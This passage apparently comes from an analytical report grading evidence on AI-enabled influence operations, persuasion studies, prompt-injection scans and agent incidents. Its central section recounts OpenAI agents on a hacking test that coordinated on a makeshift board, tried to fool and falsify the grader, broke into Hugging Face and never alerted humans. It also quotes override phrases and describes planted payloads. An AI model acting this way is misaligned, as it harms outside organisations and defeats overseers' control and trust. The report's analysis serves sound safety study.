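The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give any part of the bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The claim that AI was "more than 3x" as effective compares these increases, not the total amounts given.

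Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated their views again. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

The participants were also paid volunteers who typically spent 10 to 14 minutes talking to a stranger, and few people would give a political message that much attention. Human persuaders may do better face to face than in text. The study is grade 1 because it ran on a purpose-built platform with people who had agreed to take part.

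### The secret experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). The forum's members hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment. The researchers reviewed the replies before posting them.

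University researchers used AI bots to post more than 1,700 comments on Reddit, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. In many of the comments, the bots posed as invented people. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The team also had a second AI system scan users' profiles to tailor the replies, according to Vice's *AI chatbots secretly ran a mind control experiment on Reddit*.

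*Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers and told the forum's 3.8 million members on the last weekend of April 2025. The moderators called the experiment unauthorised. They said they did not oppose research in general and pointed to an experiment that OpenAI had run on an offline archive of the forum. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the study. They wrote that the topic's importance made the study crucial "even if it meant disobeying the rules", according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*.

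The university at first stood by its approval of the study, though it said the lead researcher had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the company prepared legal demands against the researchers. The university told 404 Media that it was investigating and that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

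One widely circulated result, reported in PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, was that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The researchers could count successes because the forum lets users award a "delta" to a comment that changed their mind.

There are good reasons to distrust that ratio. Without a published paper, reviewers can't check which comments the team counted or how it calculated the human rate. The researchers also didn't assign a group of people to answer the same posts under the same conditions. Ordinary commenters may reply late or for fun, and few will have studied the other person's posting history or falsely claimed to be a trauma counsellor to help their argument. The ratio therefore mixes the effect of AI writing with the effects of profiling and lying. Hackenburg and colleagues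 avoided most of these problems by assigning partners at random, and found that the advantage over ordinary people was much smaller, at a little under three to one.

Reddit's spam filters also hid 21 of the team's 34 accounts from other users at some point, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. Fewer people may have seen the comments as a result. The other 13 accounts got past the filters.

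The case is hard to grade because it was research, but it belongs with the real-world cases because its subjects hadn't consented. The claim of deception is grade 5, since the comments were public and the researchers admitted posting them. The claim that the comments changed minds is grade 4 at best, because it relies on the researchers' own count.

### Influence operations that used Claude

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. In September 2026, Anthropic described nine that had misused Claude. Governments, state media, private firms and political groups ran them. Three of the operations show how much the methods vary.

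Anthropic traced the largest set of fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The agency ran about 70 websites that looked like independent local newsrooms, each with its own X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts that commented on the stories. It used Claude to add a political slant to real articles, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Because the sites followed no single ideology, Anthropic concluded that the agency was selling influence to clients, but Anthropic couldn't identify them. Like the Pravda websites, these sites had few real readers. The case is grade 3.

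In a second operation, a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used a single Claude account to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that already had an audience. All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, had reported that the Russian mercenary company Wagner created the station in 2017. The operator told Claude to work pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into the stories and to remove signs of machine writing. Claude also drafted staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, but it refused to name real people as militants in material meant to prompt the security forces to act against them. Local news outlets and Telegram channels carried some of the station's content. Anthropic gives no listener figures and is the only source for Claude's part in broadcasts that reached the public,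 so the case is grade 4.

The third used AI in private conversations. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group in exile. The operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and imitate his style. They then cloned his account and used the agent to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted impostor. The impostor accounts also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. The operators analysed about 52,000 archived messages and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. This case is also grade 4, because only Anthropic confirms that the operators deceived real people.

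Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, suggest that others have prepared for this kind of personal targeting on a larger scale. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University made the documents public in August 2025. They said GoLaxy had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and had already worked on campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The documents are at most grade 3 evidence of the company's capacity. They don't show that it changed anyone's mind, and a company may exaggerate in its own documents what its product can do.

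### Dark Clark

In OpenAI's most far-reaching case, a Russian operation that the company calls Dark Clark hired local researchers to work for the Social Research Center, a research organisation it ran in Latin America. The operators managed the centre through an invented manager, "Mia Clark", and the researchers apparently did not know that they were working for Russians. OpenAI described this operation and an Iranian one in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. The centre published more than 60 articles, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*.

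The operators also posed as education officials and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. They claimed in reports to their superiors that some schools had complied and sent photographs. OpenAI confirmed that stories about the events then appeared in Peruvian and Polish media. A Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one of them. In Bolivia, the group spread a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The government denied this, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian article that relays NBC News.

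OpenAI did not say how many accounts it had banned or who ultimately ran the operation, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. OpenAI couldn't corroborate everything in the operators' reports, and had seen them ask ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. The case is grade 4 because OpenAI is the source that connects these events to the operation.

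It is doubtful that AI contributed much to this success. Impersonating officials and hiring people under false pretences are old methods. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material. They did use ChatGPT for some fake documents and audio scripts, but the centre's employees appear to have done much of its published research themselves (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

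### How analysts measure reach

Both companies use the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. It has six categories, based on how far material spreads from where it started. Category 1 material stays within one community on one platform. Categories 2 and 3 cover wider spread across communities and platforms. An operation reaches Category 4 when traditional media carry its material and Category 5 when prominent people such as politicians respond to it. Category 6 is for operations that lead to policy changes or other concrete action, or that call for violence.

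The table lists the nine operations Anthropic reported and three that OpenAI reported: Dark Clark, the Iranian operation in the same publication, and the International Burke Institute, a fake Israeli think tank. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed the institute in August.

| Category | Operations |
|---|---|
| 1 | A Kenyan campaign that produced tweets in batches of 50 |
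| 2 | LKM's news sites; about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters; the Iranian exile group |
| 3 | Iranian state propaganda bodies; fake news for rural Bangladesh; a campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates; the International Burke Institute |
| 4 | The Central African radio station; articles by Iran's fake journalists |
| 5 | Dark Clark |
| No rating given | Staff at Russian state media who used Claude as an editor |

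Only four of the twelve clearly got their material into media with an established audience: the radio station, the Russian state outlets, the fake journalists and Dark Clark. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen online outlets under seven invented bylines. Their social media comments did much worse, and OpenAI rated them Category 2, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations*. A Category 3 operation can also have little reach. The Burke Institute's posts got few views, and its Telegram channels had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*.

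The numbers an operation reports about itself are even less reliable than its category. The dashboard for the Malaysian accounts let users set how many artificial views each target should get, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. Dark Clark's operators and the Iranian group both seem to have exaggerated their results to their superiors, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

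The scale also measures only how far material travels, so a broadcast that convinces no one can reach Category 4, well above a private conversation that changes someone's mind. To find out whether a campaign changed opinions, researchers would have to survey people who had seen it and comparable people who hadn't, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their control group. Neither company based its ratings on such surveys. The Polish politician's response and the Bolivian denial show that Dark Clark got attention, but not that it changed anyone's view of Ukraine or the Bolivian government.

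### What low engagement means

These results could mean that people have overstated the threat. Anthropic found that most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. AI makes propaganda cheaper to write, but propaganda was never scarce, and getting people to read it is harder than writing it. Discussing their own findings, Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that the number of people who see a message can matter more for mass persuasion than how persuasive it is. The operations that found an audience did so through radio stations, news outlets and hired staff, all of which existed long before chatbots.

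The other interpretation is that we mostly see the operations that failed. Anthropic often catches an operation while its operators are still preparing it, so some would otherwise have found an audience. Anthropic also sees only what happens on Claude. As OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes, operators may use different models at different stages, and those who run an open model on their own computers don't show up in any AI company's records.

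Others who might notice manipulation have cut back. Myers reports in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* that Meta and other social media companies have scaled down the teams that policed election disinformation, and that the Trump administration has dismantled the government teams that worked on it. The Zurich experiment is the best evidence that a careful operation can go unnoticed. Reddit said it hadn't known about the experiment, which ran for four months on a well-moderated forum.

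The first reading is more convincing for mass campaigns. A campaign that changed public opinion across a country would have to reach many people, and some would probably notice the material even if they couldn't tell who was behind it. The Zurich team stayed hidden partly because 1,700 comments are very few on a forum of that size.

Manipulation in private conversations is harder to judge because it leaves hardly any public trace. AI also did best in such conversations in the experiments. Besides the operation against the Iranian activist's contacts, Anthropic describes a Chinese operator who knew no Arabic and used Claude to write to people in Syria, translate their replies as they came in and try to recruit them to inform on Uyghur fighters. This kind of manipulation doesn't need a large audience, so the lack of one doesn't show whether it worked.

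## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Nobody at OpenAI wanted this attack, whereas the people behind the influence campaigns meant to deceive someone. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill and had left the isolated environment where OpenAI ran it. No outsider had hijacked or altered them, so they count as out-of-scope systems. The break-in is grade 5 and is better corroborated than any attack described so far.

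### The test and the message board

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a "flag", hidden data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests.

Many of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. The test's designers estimate that in 30 to 40% of the tasks, the chosen flaw can't be used to break in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own tests. Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass.

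*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The three spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the models wrote as they worked.

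OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store, called Artifactory. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could create folders there, and it used a folder's name to ask for help. Other agents saw the folder and replied by creating their own. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

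The agents took less than four hours to work out how to calculate the flag for any task, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. Instead, they spent days looking for a way to fool the check they expected.

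Hundreds of agents divided up this work. Some tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, some to falsify the record of their own actions, and some to find out how the scorer worked. One agent, which had a much larger computing budget than the one that started the board, sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. It had others recruit agents that were nearly out of budget to run experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own chances of passing, and many agreed.

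### The break-in

Some agents turned to Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier runs of the test, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset designed to make the Hugging Face server processing it reveal the server's files, including production credentials. Many agents working on other projects switched to Hugging Face. That afternoon, another agent ran commands on the company's servers.

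About 700 agents took part in all. Of the 533 that were established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrative access in several clusters (groups of linked servers). Around 01:30 on 12 July, most of the agents coordinating the attack stopped at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. The rest carried on until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

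According to OpenAI, its agents ran commands on 41 of the processes that handle datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system, along with dozens of keys for other companies' services. They copied private data, including a 731 MB file from one user's account. They altered a private code repository, but the change never reached a product.

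Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets and apps, and that it checked its published software and found it clean. At the time, it was still working out whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, but neither it nor OpenAI describes any destruction of data.

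The attack had other victims besides Hugging Face. The agents launched part of it from a test environment that someone had rented from Modal, a cloud company, and they stored stolen material in an account whose password its owner had exposed. On 19 July, agents also took over parts of OpenAI's research systems, where they read 956 stored secrets.

### Two companies with matching evidence

Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The company described a malicious dataset, stolen credentials and many automated actions, and said it didn't know which model was behind them. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later technical timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

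Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct the attack with commercial AI models. Unlike OpenAI's agents during the attack, these models had safety filters, which blocked Hugging Face's requests for containing real attack commands. Hugging Face had to use an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers instead.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. It began to suspect its agents after the alert on 19 July about activity in its research systems. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its clean-up and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server while investigating. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly disclosed what it had found.

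Hugging Face described the attack first, and OpenAI then found the other half of the evidence in its own records. The espionage campaign run through Claude Code still lacks evidence from both sides, because no victim has come forward. OpenAI also had little to gain from saying it had lost control of its agents, although a company can use even an embarrassing incident to show how capable its models are.

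The investigation by Wijk and colleagues adds detail, but it was only partly independent of OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could study, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Because there was so much to read, they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The evidence that the break-in happened doesn't depend on their work, but the count of 1,200 agents and the findings on motive rely on records that only OpenAI holds.

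### Where the accounts differ

The accounts agree on the course of the attack. They disagree on several points about the agents.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Why the agents attacked | To find answers to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |
| Credentials found on 10 July | 14 | 2 |
| Whether they got what they wanted | They "successfully completed" their objectives | By 13 July, they had found no general way to fool the scorer |
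| Whether they falsified records | No attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see | At least 96 transcripts contain falsified results, all of them small tests |

The disagreement about motive is partly about emphasis. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol sort 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by motive. It classified about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. But 97 showed some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records, so most showed interest in both. The investigators didn't have time to check the sorting carefully.

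Still, METR's version is more convincing. By the time of the attack, the agents could already calculate their flags, and many were sure that their tasks had no proper solution, so a stolen answer would have been little use to them. OpenAI's version fits the first days better, when agents asked on the board for public material about their tasks. The press also gave OpenAI's version in July. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

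The transcripts contradict the same article's claim that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). These concerns rarely limited what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

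The falsified records matter because anyone investigating an incident like this has to rely on the logs. Wijk and colleagues found only obvious tests, in about 7% of the transcripts, and the agents seemed to be trying to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. The investigators say they can't rule out more skilful falsification, which would be harder to find.

OpenAI has also changed how it describes the main model. In July, it referred to "an even more capable pre-release" model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August, it called the model an internal prototype that it had never intended to release. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the prototype contributed indirectly to public products, for example by producing training data for them.

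### Why nobody had compromised the agents

OpenAI's agents acted against OpenAI's wishes, but no outsider had planted text for them to read or changed their weights, instructions or tools. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which attributes the actions to the models and their circumstances.

The message board is the part of this case that most resembles a hijack. Agents read messages from strangers there and often did what the messages said, much as a hijacked assistant obeys instructions planted in an email. Of the 100 agents that the investigators had sorted, 25 joined the attack at least partly because another agent had assigned them work or because agents were dividing it up. But the messages came from other OpenAI agents with the same aim. An outsider who could write to the board might well have steered some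 of the agents, which would have made the case a hijack.

OpenAI's training had encouraged this behaviour. The company had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. When it reviewed past training runs, it found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them. In one exercise, an agent had to change the time shown on a social media post but had no tool for this. It gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and earned the reward. This shows that a developer can unintentionally train a system to break into things. Such training isn't alteration in the sense that applies to Grok, since OpenAI had every right to train its own model.

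### A partial replication

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, a November paper, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) at Texas A&M University test whether other agents would take the first step towards such an attack. Their method, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds reported incidents offline and compares each one with a control that lacks only the supposed cause. In the Hugging Face test, the agents lacked a key they needed, and 11 of 35 asked for it on a shared board, compared with none of 70 when the board wasn't listed.

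The difference is much too large to be chance, but it's less surprising than it looks, because an agent can hardly ask for help on a board it doesn't know about. The more useful result is that nearly a third of the agents asked for help when they could. In the real incident, an agent first had to think of making a board.

The replication couldn't reproduce most of what made the attack serious. OpenAI has restricted access to the model that drove the attack, and even METR's investigators couldn't run it. A few dozen offline sessions also can't recreate tens of thousands of agents working side by side for days, the unknown flaws that let them escape, or an intrusion into a real company's servers. The replication is grade 1, and it supports only the claim that agents will use an unofficial channel to get something they lack.

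### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

Anthropic's tests also harmed outsiders. On 30 July, the company disclosed that two Claude models and an internal one had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. These breaches are grade 4 because Anthropic is the only party known to have confirmed them. They seem to have been much smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, which involved 700 cooperating agents, but they make it harder to dismiss that attack as a freak accident.

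In September, the Australian government opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals, including statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Wang and colleagues also recreated this case. Agents on five current models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 runs, and in none of 30 control runs. The access itself is grade 3 because it isn't clear that anyone lost anything, but it required neither a swarm of agents nor a newly discovered flaw. Any office could have a saved sign-in like the one used in the replication.

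### What happened afterwards

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It has since tightened restrictions on research systems' internet access and extended the automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning, aiming to alert staff within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they broke into Hugging Face, but no outsider has tested that claim.

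METR has asked AI companies to give independent researchers access to models and training data, and to let them lead or review investigations into the worst incidents. It had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

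Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it wasn't clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its report, and questions about liability were likely. California filed a complaint against OpenAI on 17 November 2026. The state still has to prove its allegations, so the complaint isn't new evidence of what the agents did. The lawsuit could produce new evidence, though, because courts can order companies to hand over private records.

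### Bad testing or dangerous agents

The incident can be read as a failure of testing practice, and plenty of evidence supports that reading. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, days to work on them and a shared service that let them communicate, and it turned off safeguards that its customers get. It also had warnings. On 26 May, one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym and a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. It rebuilt the service and restarted its hacking tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signals and failed to act on them.

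The remedies are mostly familiar as well. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating systems that run code, limiting what each credential can do and monitoring the accounts that machines use. It describes only the agents' speed and autonomy as new, not their methods.

OpenAI says the danger was much lower under normal conditions. In preliminary experiments it ran after the incident, it gave models the same instructions and software as its customers' versions, and their tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. That drop is less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents that can share what they find. A single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others followed.

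The other reading is that capable agents are a threat even without an attacker. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". Poor testing explains why the agents could get out and why nobody stopped them, but not why they broke into another company after writing that they shouldn't, or how they found flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, although these copies had fewer safeguards.

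Both readings are right about part of the case, and the second depends on the first. The agents were able and willing to attack a stranger to pass a test, and OpenAI gave them the chance through a long run of mistakes. The case shows that an AI system can do serious harm to outsiders when nobody has compromised it. It doesn't show how often agents would do so in everyday use, with their normal safeguards and without days to spend on an impossible task. The Medicare case is better evidence on that question, because a saved login is a far more common mistake than the ones OpenAI made.

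## How often such attacks happen: web scans and incident counts

A handful of well-documented cases can't show how common attacks on or with AI systems are, so researchers have counted attempts and incidents. Some have searched web pages, job applications and emails for text planted to influence an AI system. Others have collected reports of AI agents causing harm and sorted them by cause. Planted instructions are easy to find, but in one carefully checked collection they caused only 2 of the 72 incidents that did harm outside tests.

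### Google's search of the web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. The archive mostly contains blogs, forums and other static pages. It has little social media content because it skips sites that require a login or disallow copying.

False alarms were the main difficulty. A search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" mostly finds articles about prompt injection, because security researchers quote those phrases to explain it. Google therefore searched for common phrases, had its Gemini model judge what the text was for and whether it was out of place on the page, and then had people review the results.

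Much of what remained was harmless or commercial. Some website owners hid jokes, such as an instruction to tweet like a bird. Others wanted AI systems to add context to their summaries, recommend the owner's business over its competitors, or stay away from the site. One site tried to send AI agents to a page that never finished loading. A few pages contained instructions to steal data, and Google's example came from a website owner running an experiment. Several others contained instructions to delete the files on the user's computer, which Google thought was unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

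The attacks Google found were unsophisticated partly because it searched for well-known phrases, which more sophisticated attacks may not use. The email in the EchoLeak demonstration never mentioned AI, so such a search would probably have missed it. The email would also have been in an employee's inbox, which no public archive covers.

Google found 32% more malicious cases in the February 2026 archive than in the one from November 2025, but didn't publish the number for either month. The rise could be from 25 cases to 33, or from 25,000 to 33,000. Chance could easily explain the smaller rise, since a count of 25 typically varies by about 5 from one sample to the next. One person adding a hidden line to every page of a large site could also produce the whole increase. And if Google counted pages and the archive grew from 2 billion to 2.64 billion, the number of malicious pages would rise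 by 32% even if they were no more common than before.

Press accounts of the 32% increase in malicious attempts don't mention that a percentage without a base doesn't show how fast the problem is growing. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* reports the figure, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* calls it a "sharp uptick". Google expects the attacks to become more common and more advanced, and it may be right. By August, Underhill (2026) was reporting in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for them.

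### Planted pages without known victims

In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published its own findings in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten live web pages with planted instructions. One told AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal and listed the steps. Another told them to delete what looked like a backup folder. Several of the examples seem fairly innocuous, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* notes. One page falsely claimed that copyright law forbade any answer about it and asked for a poem about corn instead. A blog's hidden footer told AI systems to credit the blog's author and keep repeating the word "cows".

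Even some of the alarming pages may not be criminal. The page with the request for a secret key also had an instruction for the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking exercise. Another had the label "AI funnies" in its code. Sewani suggests the label was there to fool anyone who inspected the page, but the page's author may have been joking.

Sewani doesn't identify any AI system that obeyed these pages or anyone who lost money or data. Yet he concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", and Forcepoint has since called the ten finds "working attacks". Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, wrote that people were now carrying out such attacks against AI systems in everyday use. A planted page shows only that someone wrote an instruction. For the instruction to cause harm, an agent must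 read the page, follow the instruction and have the necessary access, such as access to a payment account.

Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks research team, found similar pages in its own monitoring. It reports that 28.6% of the instructions were meant to make an AI produce irrelevant text and 14.2% were meant to destroy data, but it doesn't say how many pages it found. It also rates severity by what the author intended, so a hidden comment with instructions for an AI to delete its database counts as "critical" even if no AI with a database ever reads it.

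Unit 42's best example, reported in December 2025, is a clearly criminal page that advertised "military glasses" as part of a scam and contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve the ad. The page's author had good reason to expect an AI system to read it. However, Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack fooled an ad checker in use.

We can't add the counts from these scans together because the scans overlap. The page with the $5,000 request appears in both Forcepoint's and Unit 42's lists. All the planted pages are grade 3.

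### Hidden text in job applications

Job applications allow a better estimate, because researchers know how many documents they searched. For *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 CVs held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company that took part in the study. They looked for text that software can read but people can't see. Their main detector picked out passages in tiny letters or in the same colour as the background, and a language model then judged whether each was a deliberate trick or a formatting accident. This method flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1%.

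The researchers call this a conservative lower bound, but their own checks don't quite support that. They checked 62,029 of the CVs with a second detector, which compared an image of each page with the text that software extracted from it. The main detector had flagged 793 of these CVs, and a manual review suggested that about 683 were real cases. The second detector found 41 more, bringing the total to about 724 known cases, fewer than the 793 originally flagged.

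The researchers also read 100 CVs that both detectors had cleared and found nothing hidden in them. But a sample of 100 can't rule out that as many as 3% of the cleared CVs had hidden content, which would be far more than the detectors caught. The true share of CVs with hidden content could be slightly below 1% or well above it.

More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained no instructions. Applicants had mostly hidden keywords, such as lists of skills, to score better in automatic matching. Zhang and colleagues count this as prompt injection, but hidden keywords also work on ordinary software that searches for words. Between 0.6% and 0.8% of CVs already used hidden text from 2019 to 2023. Based on the percentages they give, only about 139 CVs, or one in 1,400, contained an instruction to an AI system.

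The share of such CVs had fallen by late 2025 in both of the study's data sets. In the longer one, it jumped to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. In the other, it fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to 1.0% in late 2025, although the estimated number of such CVs kept growing because more people were applying. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers became aware of the practice. The study's abstract nevertheless describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, and *ResumeShield* (2026), a later paper on defences, repeats this.

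Nobody knows whether the hidden text got anyone a job, because the researchers had no hiring decisions to compare it with. Laboratory results vary by model. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test with equally good candidates in which injected descriptive text succeeded 86.2% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 7.4% with GPT-4o-mini. The CVs are grade 3 because a better candidate may have lost an interview to one of these applicants, but nobody has identified such a candidate.

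### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

Ordinary businesses also plant instructions. Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some companies were adding a second request, which told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company in later conversations.

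Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one security company. Free tools for making the buttons are advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

This is good evidence (grade 3) that companies try to hijack assistants for advertising. Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the instruction, or whether anyone got worse advice. It said only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer occurred. Its examples of harm, such as a business that fails after a biased assistant recommends cryptocurrency, are invented.

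### What the incident catalogues contain

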